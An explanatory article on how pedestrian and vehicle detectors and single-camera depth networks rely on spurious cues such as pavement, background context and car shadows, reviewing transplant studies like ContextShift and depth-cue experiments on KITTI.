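# Spurious features and shortcut reliance in pedestrian and vehicle detection models

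## What is a spurious feature in road-user detection?

A pedestrian or vehicle detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs boxes around the road users in it, each with a class and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems and automated vehicles rely on these detectors to avoid hitting road users. Developers train them on images that annotators have labeled with the correct boxes, and the detector learns whatever patterns in the images help predict those boxes. Many of these patterns are part of the road user, such as a head above shoulders, a pair of legs, or the outline of a car body, but others come from what usually accompanies the road user, such as the sidewalk behind a pedestrian. A spurious feature is a property that accompanies the object but isn't part of it. A detector that relies on one can score well on a benchmark and still miss a person who appears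 without it.

Pavement can only affect a pedestrian's box if it enters the calculation somewhere, so the calculation comes first.

### From image to boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) described a detector whose steps many later designs keep in some form. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists it as a leading choice where accuracy matters, including in autonomous driving. The image first passes through the backbone, a stack of layers usually pretrained on another task, which turns pixels into a coarse grid of features, typically with about 2,400 positions. At each position, a small network scores nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three proportions, as object or background. It also computes four numbers for each box that shift and stretch it to fit the object. This produces about 21,600 candidate boxes, of which the detector keeps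 a few hundred. A further stage uses the features inside each remaining box to predict a class and a confidence.

The detector then drops every box whose confidence falls below a threshold the developer chose. Several boxes usually remain around the same person. The standard remedy, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box, deletes any that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next most confident box left.

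"Overlap" here means intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 40 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 10, share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. IoU is also used to label training examples. Ren and colleagues labelled a reference box as positive if its IoU with an annotated box exceeded 0.7 (or was the highest available), as negative if it stayed below 0.3 for every annotated box, and ignored the rest. A positive example can therefore have nearly 30% of its area outside the annotated box. The annotated box also includes some pavement, because a pedestrian's body does not fill a rectangle.

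*You Only Look Once* (2015), which introduces a faster design without a separate candidate stage, defines a box's confidence as the probability that it contains an object multiplied by its expected IoU with the true box. A low value can therefore mean doubt that an object is present or a badly fitting box.

Benchmarks compare the final boxes with the annotated ones. A labelled pedestrian counts as missed if no box overlaps it sufficiently (an IoU of 0.5 is a common requirement), and the miss rate is the share of labelled objects missed. Lowering the confidence threshold for keeping a box reduces misses but increases false alarms. Average precision (AP) covers all confidence thresholds. To calculate it, evaluators rank the boxes by confidence and, after each box, record the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of labelled objects found so far). AP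 is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For example, suppose there are three labelled pedestrians and four boxes that are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 at the three correct boxes, and AP is the mean of these values, 0.92. Both scores pool all objects, so a miss on an empty motorway counts the same as a miss in a crowd.

### Why a box carries information from outside it

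Each number in the feature grid depends only on a limited patch of the image, called its receptive field. In Faster R-CNN with the VGG-16 backbone, the patch behind each candidate box is 228 pixels on each side. A distant pedestrian whose box is 20 pixels wide and 50 high fills about 2% of that patch, and the rest is road, sky, parked cars and pavement. Although the later stage takes features only from inside the candidate box, each of those features already summarises pixels outside it.

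The figure of 228 pixels overstates the practical reach. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, pointed out that a central pixel can influence a unit along many paths through the network and a pixel at the rim along very few. Influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian. In a plain stack of layers, the theoretical field widens in proportion to the number of layers, but the region with real influence widens only with the square root of that number. For twenty layers of 3-by-3 filters with equal weights, their formula gives a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels inside a field 41 pixels wide. Subsampling between layers widens the influential region considerably, and so does training, to some extent. The object and the strip immediately around it therefore matter most, and for a pedestrian that strip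 is very often pavement.

Other designs have no such limit. *You Only Look Once* predicts every box from features of the entire image. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector built on attention, a type of layer that updates each element of the feature grid with information from all the others. DETR fills a fixed number of slots, each with a box or "no object". Training pairs every labelled object with exactly one slot, which penalises duplicates and removes the need for non-maximum suppression. Each slot can use the whole image as context, and Carion and colleagues suspect that this is why DETR clearly beat Faster R-CNN on large objects. If they are right, the same access to context that allows a detector to rely on spurious features also improves detection.

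### Spurious features and shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that fit the training data and do well on standard benchmarks, where the test images are sampled in the same way, but fail under more demanding conditions. In their demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in images where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between shape and corner, because it had learned to classify by position.

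A spurious feature is thus present in the data whether or not any model uses it, while a shortcut is something a model does. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) define this formally in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. A correlation between the label and an input feature is spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Relevance depends on the task, so if the task is to map footways, pavement is the relevant feature and the pedestrian is the spurious one.

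Ye and colleagues, in *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), instead define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect, and the objection seems right for detection. If every pedestrian in a training set stood on pavement and nothing else did, pavement would predict pedestrians perfectly but still not be part of a pedestrian. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, add that when cues are perfectly aligned like this, the data cannot determine which of them the task is about, so someone has to specify it.

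Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations by their origin. A world-induced correlation holds in reality. For example, waterbirds live near water, so a bird classifier can use the water. A sampling-induced correlation comes from how the data were collected, as when all the photographs of waterbirds happen to carry a photographer's signature and those of landbirds do not. In road-user detection, better data collection can remove a correlation that arose from recording in one city with one camera, but not the correlation between pedestrians and pavements, because a perfectly representative sample would reproduce it.

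Researchers have examined five kinds of cue in road-user detection: context, image position, texture, dataset characteristics and rendering traces. Context is everything in the image outside the object, including the background, other objects and the object's place in the scene. Image position is a cue because, when a forward-facing camera films a level road, distant objects meet the ground higher in the frame than near ones, and pedestrians appear mostly within one band of the frame. DETR receives position as an explicit input. Texture, such as that of cloth or paintwork, belongs to the object, so it counts as spurious only where the detector should rely on outline and form. Dataset characteristics include the cameras, the cities and the annotators' conventions, and rendering traces are marks that simulation software leaves on synthetic images. Both are sampling-induced almost by definition.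 Context and position are mostly world-induced, though a fixed camera height makes position partly sampling-induced.

### A figure on the motorway

In a made-up training set, pavement lies behind 95% of the pedestrian boxes and 20% of the other candidate boxes. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if the box holds a pedestrian, divided by its probability if the box does not. This ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, for pavement and 0.05/0.80, or 1/16, for its absence.

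Now take a distant figure whose body alone gives a likelihood ratio of 10, and let the prior odds be even. If body and background are independent pieces of evidence once the class is given, the ratios multiply:

| Evidence | Odds of a pedestrian | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Body alone | 10 | 0.91 |
| Body, with pavement behind | 10 × 4.75 = 47.5 | 0.98 |
| Body, on a motorway | 10 × 0.0625 = 0.625 | 0.38 |

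At a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports the figure on the pavement but rejects the same figure on the motorway, where the likelihood ratio for a pedestrian would have to be above 16. On the pavement, a ratio above 0.21 is enough, so the detector also accepts shapes whose appearance counts almost five to one against a pedestrian. Some of those shapes will be bins and signposts.

On the training data, no rule using the same evidence makes fewer errors than this one. Of every 100 training boxes with that much body evidence and no pavement, 38 contain a pedestrian and 62 contain something else, so rejecting them all produces 38 errors and accepting them all produces 62. On a motorway, however, pavement is missing behind everything, including people and guard rails, so its absence does not help distinguish pedestrians from other objects. Its likelihood ratio there is 1, and the probability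 should be 0.91, based on the body evidence alone.

Pedestrians are rare on motorways, and a detector may allow for that, but the ratio of one sixteenth does not measure this rarity. The ratio comes from boxes in the training set, most of them perhaps from city streets, and would be the same if people walked along motorways every day. Rarity also doesn't determine how much harm a miss does. If a miss does more than 1.6 times the harm of a false alarm, it is better to report a box at 0.38, and for a person on a motorway the factor is surely far larger.

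That suggests lowering the threshold, and in the example it would work. Real detectors may not be so obliging. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that varies how well object and background go together, found that detectors under such changes tended to lose predictions altogether, in a pattern that points to missing candidate boxes more than to lowered confidence. A lower threshold cannot bring back a box that never formed. The benchmark also departs from the example in another way: performance was best at middling compatibility and fell off towards both extremes, whereas multiplied odds would only rise as the background became more typical. For object recognition, by contrast, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports a steady decline as the background grows more distant in meaning from the object. The two disagree about highly typical backgrounds and agree about the unfamiliar ones, which is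 where the motorway belongs. (Experimenters have also cut objects out and pasted them into foreign scenes to test this directly.)

### When context is legitimate evidence

Using context can still be legitimate. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, gives the example of a car wheel that cannot be identified from local features alone, and notes that people also infer a half-hidden object from its surroundings. If a pedestrian is so blurred or covered that the body's likelihood ratio is only 0.5, the body alone gives a probability of 0.33, and the detector misses the person. Pavement in the background raises the probability to 0.70, and the detector finds them. Removing context would let the detector find the person on the motorway but make it miss this one.

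Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, arrange such cases on a scale from backgrounds that are critical to recognition, through those that are helpful or uninformative, to those that are misleading. For example, snow behind a cheetah photographed in South Africa would lead a model to mistake it for a snow leopard. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) makes the same observation about buildings in satellite images. Neighbouring buildings are usually in the same condition, so relying on them helps a model on average but hurts it when a building differs from its neighbours.

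On this reading, whether a model is using a correlation legitimately or as a shortcut depends partly on whether the correlation holds wherever the vehicle will drive. The test has to specify those conditions because no correlation generalises to all conceivable ones. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% judged spuriousness by causation. The most common test, in 44%, was whether a correlation generalises, but researchers rarely said to which conditions. A correlation with no causal link can be dependable. For example, the moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so night-time brightness predicts tides fairly well although it does not move any water. The fact that road users rest on the ground is similarly dependable context. Pavement behind pedestrians is dependable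 context for a shuttle confined to a few town streets, but not for a car that also uses motorways.

The other part is whether the object alone is enough for detection. It was for the distant figure, whose body alone scored 0.91. Pavement could add almost nothing to that score, so the detector was using a shortcut when it rejected the figure for lack of pavement. If the half-hidden pedestrian stood on the motorway instead, the detector would miss them with or without the pavement rule, because 0.33 is below the threshold. That miss would come from too little evidence, so work on spurious features would not fix it.

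A detector that relies on a spurious feature can still have a low benchmark error when the test images share the correlations of the training images. For example, one detector might find every pedestrian with pavement behind them and none without, while another misses one pedestrian in twenty regardless of background. If 95% of test pedestrians have pavement behind them, both detectors have a miss rate of 5%, but on a motorway, where there is no pavement, the first would miss everyone. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that testers cannot use the score to distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule as long as they draw their images from the same distribution as the training set. Splitting the score by background would reveal the first detector's reliance on pavement, since a test set of 1,000 pedestrians would include 50 without it. But somebody has to think of pavement beforehand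 and label it, and those 50 pedestrians may all be crossing city streets, in which case the test would not show how either detector performs on a motorway.

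## Do detectors still find road users in unfamiliar surroundings?

The detector in the worked example missed a pedestrian because there was no pavement behind them. Testing whether real detectors make this mistake requires showing them the same object in different surroundings, and the easiest way to do that is to cut the object out of one photograph and paste it into another. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, called this object transplanting and tried it on five detectors of the time.

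### An elephant in the living room

Their pictures came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes and an annotated outline around each object. For each test, they picked two images at random, copied an object from one along its outline, and pasted it into the other. They moved the pasted object across the picture in 10-pixel steps and ran the detector at each position, which makes about a thousand test images from a photograph of ordinary size.

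"The Elephant in the Room" takes its title from an example in which an elephant is pasted into a picture of a living room. A Faster R-CNN detector with a strong backbone missed the elephant at many positions and labelled it a chair at one. The detector also stopped detecting a cup and some books elsewhere in the room, and relabelled a chair as a couch. Such changes affected even objects that the elephant did not overlap.

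A detector may fail on an elephant indoors because it has never seen one there, so the researchers also copied objects from one place to another within the same image. Detectors still made errors. They labelled a cow's foot near a television as a remote control, and the lower part of a half-covered plant as a handbag or a cup when a person's hand was nearby. These look like errors from context, since remote controls tend to lie near televisions.

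For 29 images, the researchers also counted how often the pasted object disturbed the detections already there. They matched the boxes from before and after pasting by class and overlap, and called a position affected if the average overlap fell below 0.5. That happened at 20.6% of positions. Much of this was due to obstruction, as the figure fell to 4.5% once they excluded positions where the pasted object covered part of an existing detection. Both percentages concern the objects originally in the picture. The researchers give striking examples but no count for the pasted object, which corresponds to a person on a motorway.

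Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested several possible causes. The pasted object hides parts of others, and its cut-out edge is sharper than edges in ordinary photographs. Subsampling inside the network can make the output change when an object shifts slightly. Non-maximum suppression can spread a change across the image, because a box that disappears no longer suppresses its neighbours, which may then suppress others. The network may also have learned which objects usually appear together. But they mainly suspected what they called feature interference, in which pixels belonging to something else affect the features used to classify an object.

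They demonstrated this on a half-hidden cat that a detector had labelled a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When they also blanked the non-cat pixels inside the box, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog". Both the background inside the box and the area outside it affected the class, as expected from the receptive fields described earlier, but this is only one example.

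Borji (2020) repeated the transplant test in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, this time measuring average precision (AP), and found less disruption. He pasted nine objects, including a train, a horse and an oven, into 100 fashion photographs each, and four detectors reached a mean AP of 0.56. The bear scored 0.87 and the surfboard 0.06, though the surfboard seemed hard for people too. The same detectors averaged about 0.58 on ordinary COCO images at the same overlap requirement. The comparison is loose because COCO contains many small objects that lower the score, but it suggests that the well-known failure to detect a transplanted elephant is less typical than its fame implies.

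### Five detectors and a graded set of backgrounds

*ContextShift*, which Dan Zlotnikov, Alex Lazarovich and Ohad Ben-Shahar released in June 2026, provides the counts that the elephant experiment lacked. It covers Faster R-CNN, a recent one-stage detector called YOLO26M, and three descendants of DETR (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE). The researchers built a set of 131,885 images from 4,952 COCO images, keeping about 24,000 unedited originals in the set for comparison. They edited some images by rotating, resizing or moving one object and filling the hole it left with an inpainting network. In others, they kept all the objects and replaced the background with a plain colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise. The total excludes images with backgrounds from real photographs because the software composed those during the test.

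| Edit in *ContextShift* | Mean change in misses | Range over the five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Object rotated | +93.5% | +61.9% to +147.0% |
| Object shrunk | +106.2% | +41.4% to +168.1% |
| Object enlarged | −8.5% | −12.3% to −5.4% |
| Object moved | +16.4% | −0.2% to +40.7% |
| Plain colour behind objects | +13.3% | −2.7% to +42.6% |
| Gradient behind objects | +19.6% | +6.2% to +51.3% |
| Blurry noise behind objects | +32.4% | +10.8% to +67.1% |
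| Real photograph behind a single object | +162.3% | +90.2% to +227.1% |

(The published summary prints −16.4% for moved objects, outside its own range. The five detectors' values average +16.4%, so the minus sign is a misprint.)

The large figures for rotation and shrinking have little to do with context. A rotated car looks different and a shrunken one has fewer pixels, so a detector could fail on either even if it made no use of the surroundings. Moving an object preserves its appearance and size. This had the smallest effect of the harmful geometric edits and barely affected YOLO26M.

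For the last row the researchers took 1,079 images that each contained a single object from one of 30 classes, including people and cars. They pasted each object onto 30 photographs of places, ranging from places where it rarely appears to places where it is common. To rank the places they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), a measure of how much more often two things occur together than chance would produce. For an object class *o* and a type of place *p*,

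NPMI(*o*, *p*) = log₂ [ P(*o*, *p*) / (P(*o*) × P(*p*)) ] / [ −log₂ P(*o*, *p*) ]

Here P(*o*) is the share of all images that contain the object, P(*p*) the share that show that type of place, and P(*o*, *p*) the share that do both. The score is −1 if the object and place never occur together, 0 if they are independent, and 1 if they only occur together. Suppose that 10% of images contain a car, 2% show a street, and 1% show a street with a car in it. The 1% is five times the 0.2% expected by chance, so the NPMI is log₂ 5 / −log₂ 0.01, or about 0.35. If 2% of images show a kitchen and 1% of those images also contain a car, the NPMI for cars and kitchens is about −0.27.

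The researchers estimated these shares by running another detector over about 1.8 million photographs of places. This method is slightly circular, because a detector that misses cars in kitchens will make cars seem rarer there than they are.

On the new backgrounds, misses rose by 90% for Deformable DETR and by 227% for Faster R-CNN, with the other three detectors in between. Total predictions fell by 31% to 44%, and false positives fell by 33% to 61%. So the detectors mostly failed by not detecting the object at all, and seldom by misclassifying it. However, part of the fall in false positives follows from the design, because the researchers only used backgrounds without detectable objects, which left less in the image to trigger a false positive.

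AP gives little warning of this. YOLO26M kept 93% of its original AP while its misses rose by 159%.

The effect of a 227% rise in misses depends on the original miss rate. A detector that originally missed 5% of objects would now miss 16%, and one that missed 20% would now miss 65%. When the researchers used all 4,952 images, most of which had several objects, and followed one object in each, misses rose by only 24% to 72%. One likely reason is that ordinary images contain many small and crowded objects that detectors miss anyway, so the same number of extra misses is a smaller percentage increase.

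The change in misses also depends on how the backgrounds are chosen. When the researchers ranked backgrounds by raw co-occurrence instead of NPMI, misses rose by about 20% for two detectors and fell by between 2% and 15% for the other three. All five still produced at least 30% fewer predictions. The drop in predictions is therefore more robust than the headline figures for misses, which hold for one particular sample of backgrounds.

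### Missing boxes or low scores?

To separate missing boxes from low confidence, *ContextShift* counted the objects that had at least one box with an IoU of 0.5 or more and a confidence of at least 0.01, instead of the usual 0.25. On the fifth of backgrounds least compatible with the object, that count fell by 22.5%. Where a box existed before and after the background swap, its confidence fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the threshold almost to zero recovered some of the lost objects but left a substantial gap. *ContextShift* presents these counts as evidence that a foreign background mainly stops the detector from forming candidate boxes.

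Faster R-CNN computes candidate boxes whatever the picture shows, so when an object ends up without a box, an early stage must have scored its candidates too low to keep or fitted them badly. The count of objects with a box covers only the final output. The small drop in confidence is an average over the objects that were still detected, which are presumably the easy ones. The picture is less clear with artificial backgrounds. Blurry noise reduced the number of objects with a box by 8.4% and the confidence of the remaining boxes by 6.3%, so both missing boxes and lower confidence contributed to the decline.

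The drop at high compatibility mentioned earlier also appears in these counts. Only 3.6% of objects lost their box in the middle fifth of backgrounds, where object and place go together about as often as chance predicts, compared with 9.9% in the most compatible fifth. The researchers suggest that a detector learns quite specific expectations about familiar scenes, such as the size of a car on a street and the light falling on it, and that a pasted car violates them. This conflict would not arise in a scene for which the detector has no such expectations.

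### Is the pasting to blame?

The main objection to all transplant studies is that the detector may be reacting to signs of pasting rather than to the new surroundings. Rosenfeld and colleagues raised this themselves when they listed abrupt edges among the possible causes, but they did not soften those edges. *ContextShift* uses software that trims a pixel from the object's outline, feathers the edge, adjusts the object's brightness by up to 15% to match the new background, and blurs the object slightly. The researchers ran the test at five levels of blending, from a raw paste to heavy smoothing. The size of the effect varied, but the shape of the curve over compatibility stayed the same.

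The comparison between backgrounds is stronger evidence, I think many readers would agree, than the blending levels.

The same software pasted every object, so seams should affect detection about equally on every background. Yet 22.5% of objects lost their bounding box on the least compatible backgrounds, compared with only 3.6% on moderately compatible ones. Lighting could still explain some of the gap, because a 15% correction won't make an object photographed in sunshine look natural in a dim interior.

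The researchers also used a scene classifier to label the place in each unedited COCO image, then sorted the resulting 36,335 pairs of objects and their real surroundings by NPMI into five equal groups. Detection was again best in the middle group. Compared with that group, the least compatible group had 23% to 35% lower AP and 29% to 66% more misses, while the most compatible group had 6% to 14% lower AP and 8% to 23% more misses. These images contained no pasted objects, so pasting cannot fully explain the differences.

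This check has its own weakness, because the five groups contain different objects, and the sorting did not account for their size or how much of each was hidden. A car in a kitchen photograph may be a few pixels seen through a window, and the detector might miss those same pixels just as easily on a street. The researchers' explanation, violated expectations, also cannot account for the extra misses in the most compatible group, since real cars on real streets have the right size and lighting. Crowding might explain those misses, because places that suit an object often contain many of them.

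Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) also avoided pasting in *FOCUS*. They used search engines to collect about 21,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, including cars and trucks, in common and uncommon settings. All eight image classifiers they tested were less accurate in the uncommon settings. Unlike detectors, classifiers don't have to locate objects, and some of the uncommon settings were night, fog and snow, which change how the object itself looks. Still, models did worse in unfamiliar surroundings both with and without pasting, so pasting probably makes the drop larger but doesn't create it.

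The empty backgrounds in *ContextShift* leave out neighbouring objects, which are also part of context. *Stranger Things* (2026) keeps one object visually constant and changes the objects around it, from ones it typically appears with to ones it is never seen with. For instance, a traffic light appears in street scenes with vehicles, but also in bedrooms and on beaches.

### Training on edited images

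If detectors fail because their training images show objects only in their usual places, adding images with other surroundings should help. *ContextShift* retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training images plus about 11,000 edited ones, with a separate run for each type of edit. On 990 unedited test images, AP rose from 0.877 without the edited images to between 0.888 and 0.904 with them. Background swaps gave 0.899, and blurry noise gave the highest AP, 0.904. The gain on ordinary images is welcome because weakening the link to context could have reduced accuracy there.

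The other results are weaker evidence than they seem. Misses per image reportedly fell by 9% to 22%, but in every run the AP and the misses per image add up to exactly 1 (0.877 and 0.123, for example, or 0.899 and 0.101). Two separately counted quantities would be unlikely to do that, so the fall in misses is probably the gain in AP restated. The number of predictions rose by 22% to 36%, but there is no count of how many of the extra predictions were false alarms.

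Training on background swaps helped only slightly on swapped backgrounds, where it should help most. The detector trained on swaps kept 39% of its AP there, compared with 35% for the detector retrained without edits. That 35% is also hard to reconcile with the 93% that YOLO26M kept in the main test. The researchers report that training on swaps also helped with the other kinds of edit, by 11.3 percentage points. However, that figure compares an average over four edits with a baseline average that also includes background swaps, on which the baseline did worst. Over the same four edits, the gain is about 0.8 points.

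### From everyday photographs to driving footage

The natural-background test in *ContextShift* pools 30 classes. Only six are ordinary road users (people, bicycles, cars, motorcycles, buses and trucks), and the others include giraffes and sinks, so none of these percentages is a miss rate for cars alone.

Driving detectors may depend on context more than COCO detectors do. COCO shows people in kitchens, on beaches and on ski slopes, so no single background reliably goes with "person". City driving data shows pedestrians from one camera height and mostly on or beside a street. However, driving detectors don't have to find pedestrians indoors, and a motorway is much more like a city street than most of the mismatched backgrounds in these tests are, so detection performance may drop less there.

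For a carmaker, the most worrying COCO results are those for small objects. When Borji placed COCO objects alone on a white background, Faster R-CNN's AP rose slightly for large objects, from 0.466 to 0.499, but fell from 0.215 to 0.075 for small ones. In *ContextShift*, blurry noise caused 22.0% of small objects to lose their boxes, compared with 8.4% of objects overall. COCO classes objects under 1,024 pixels as small, which includes the distant pedestrian from the first section, at 1,000 pixels. A detector probably has enough information to find a large, nearby pedestrian in any surroundings, but a car at motorway speed needs warning of distant ones.

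*Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (2025) describes a transplant test on driving data, which checks whether a detector still finds a car when there is no road. The test takes road users from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes filmed from a car, and from Virtual KITTI, a set of rendered driving scenes. It blends them into randomly chosen backgrounds and counts how many the detector still finds. This suits cars, but it fits the pedestrian on the motorway less well, because a motorway lacks only the pavement and a random background removes far more than that.

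*Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) masks background features in an early layer of a detector trained on Cityscapes and measures how performance changes. Masking inside the network avoids the seams that editing an image can leave, but the later layers then receive features that no real photograph would produce.

Inpainting is another way to put objects where they don't belong. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) inpaints things such as sofas, suitcases and tigers into driving images to test models that mark unfamiliar objects. As a control, it also inpaints ordinary people, cars and buses. A model that flags those as unfamiliar is reacting to the inpainting rather than the object. Transplant tests on detectors could use the same control.

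*Fail2Drive* (2026) tests whole driving systems in a simulator. In one scenario, a pedestrian crosses while the vehicle is passing a construction site, a situation where it never had to stop in the training data. Testing the whole system comes closer to what matters on the road, but a collision could be the planning software's fault even if the detector found the pedestrian.

Detectors can also use too little context. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) showed that detectors mark people pictured on a bus advertisement as pedestrians.

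## How do single-camera systems judge the distance to a vehicle?

A box around a car shows where it is in the image, but a driver-assistance system also needs the car's distance to decide whether to brake. A single camera does not measure distance, and a small car nearby can cover the same pixels as a large one further away. Kumar (2025) calls this problem scale-depth ambiguity in *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection*. To resolve it, the system needs outside knowledge, either about the car or about the camera and the road.

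### Two formulas for distance

An object of true height H at distance Z appears h = fH/Z pixels high, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At twice the distance it appears half as high. Solving for Z gives the distance from apparent size:

Z = fH / h

The other formula uses the point where the object touches the ground. On a flat road, the line of sight to the horizon runs parallel to the ground at the height of the camera, Y. The contact point lies Y metres below that line, so by the same rule it appears fY/Z pixels below the horizon. If y is the image row of the contact point and y_h the row of the horizon, both counted downwards, then

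Z = fY / (y − y_h)

The size formula works only if the system knows the object's actual height and can see the whole object. The position formula works even for unfamiliar objects, but it assumes that the road is flat as far as the object, that the object stands on the road with its contact point in view, and that the system knows the camera's height and the image row of the horizon. That row changes with the camera's pitch, its tilt up or down.

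A made-up example shows how much the horizon matters. A camera with a focal length of 720 pixels is mounted 1.65 m above the road, so fY is 1,188. A car 20 m away touches the road 59.4 pixels below the horizon. When the driver brakes, the nose dips by a third of a degree and everything in the image moves up by 4 pixels. A system that still uses the old horizon row measures 55.4 pixels and calculates 21.4 m, a small error. At 50 m, however, the contact point is only 23.8 pixels below the horizon, and the same 4-pixel shift makes the system calculate 60 m. *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping* (Szulc and Iwanowski, 2026) shows mathematically that, for monitoring cameras that map image positions onto a road, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance.

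Pitch hardly affects the size formula, because the top and bottom of the car move together in the image. The formula's weakness is that it assumes the vehicle's height. If a system mistakes a 1.8 m tall van for a 1.5 m tall car, it underestimates the distance by 17% at any range, so a van 50 m away is placed at 41.7 m. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) avoids assuming a height by measuring the lettering on number plates, whose real size is standardised. It also gives the US road-safety regulator's threshold for a forward-collision warning as 2.4 seconds to collision, which is 48 m at a closing speed of 20 m/s. With the 4-pixel error, the system would calculate 48 m when the car was 41 m away, so the warning would come about a third of a second late.

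### Cars pasted at the wrong size

Engineers can program either formula, but a neural network trained on driving images learns its own rule. *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) investigated which cue four depth networks had learned. These networks (MonoDepth, SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner) output a distance for every pixel instead of boxes around objects. The test images came from KITTI, a set of driving scenes filmed with a camera fixed to a car.

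The researchers cut objects, mostly cars, out of some KITTI images and pasted them into plausible free spaces on the road in others. They then simulated increasing the distance to up to three times the original in three ways. In the control images, the car shrank and the point where it touched the road moved towards the horizon, as happens with a real car. In a second set only the position changed, and in a third only the size.

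On the control images, three of the networks estimated the relative distance about correctly and LKVOLearner overestimated it, so pasting alone did not disrupt most of them. When only the position changed, all four still gave roughly the right distance, though with larger errors. When only the size changed and the wheels stayed in the same row of the image, all four estimated the same distance, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size.

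The networks may be right to ignore size in that last test. On a flat road, a tiny car whose wheels touch the ground at the image row corresponding to 20 m would be a tiny car 20 m away. The test shows that the networks follow vertical position when it conflicts with size, which is a concern only if they get the horizon wrong.

The networks partly corrected for changes in camera pitch. In unedited KITTI images, the true horizon moves by up to about 10 pixels as the car pitches and the terrain slopes. The horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth maps moved, on average, only 0.60 pixels for each pixel the true horizon moved. A shift of 10 pixels would therefore leave 4 uncorrected, the error in the example above. Van Dijk and de Croon measured the true horizon with a laser scanner, and noise in that measurement could by itself lower the slope of this relationship. So they also cropped the images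 at different heights, which shifts the horizon by a known amount, up to 30 pixels or 2 to 3 degrees of pitch. All four networks underestimated the shift, and their estimated distances to obstacles changed with it. They also underestimated roll, the camera's sideways tilt.

MonoDepth did not reliably detect a fridge or a dog pasted into the image, although a network that uses the contact point should in principle be able to judge the distance to any object. Its depth map showed flat road where they stood. Adding a black shadow under them made the network detect both, although it detected only the part of the fridge below the gap between its doors. Tests with an artificial car shape confirmed that the lower edge had to be both thick and dark. A completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick kept the distance error below 10%, while a white edge failed despite similar contrast with the road.

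Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow underneath, so in that dataset the shadow is a good way to find the point where a car meets the road. The shadow is also a spurious feature in the strict sense, since a fridge on the road is an obstacle whether or not it has one. MonoDepth thus combined a sound geometric cue with a shortcut, using the shadow to find the contact point on which that cue depends.

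### Do newer models use size?

Mortimer (2023), in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated these experiments on MonoDepth and added DPT, a depth network built on attention layers. DPT still used the contact point but relied on it less than MonoDepth did, and the car's size contributed to its estimates. Neither network registered the growing distance from size alone. DPT also followed changes in pitch more closely than MonoDepth and detected the fridge even when it had no shadow.

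Mortimer notes that DPT's far more varied training data could alone explain its improvement, so the attention layers may not be responsible. Its developers trained it on a large mixture of datasets from different cameras before fine-tuning it on KITTI. In such a mixture, the same image row corresponds to different distances in different images, so a fixed rule from row to distance no longer works.

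In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) froze 20 pretrained vision models and trained a probe, a small additional model that tries to predict one property, on their internal features. For the position cue, the probe had to find the horizon line, and for the size cue, it had to decide which of two objects was larger in reality. DepthAnythingV2, a specialised depth model, had the best average over the benchmark's six cues. DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion were among the top five, although neither had been trained to estimate depth. Models that did well on the cues also tended to do well at depth estimation.

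A probe can recover information from a model's internal features that the model may not use in its answers. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, measured this gap in models that answer questions about images. They rendered scenes in which the vertical positions of two objects suggested the wrong depth order, and asked which object was closer. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in 42.8% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing, while a probe on its internal features recovered the correct order in 99.0%. Strengthening that internal signal, without changing the image or the model's weights, raised accuracy to 71.4%.

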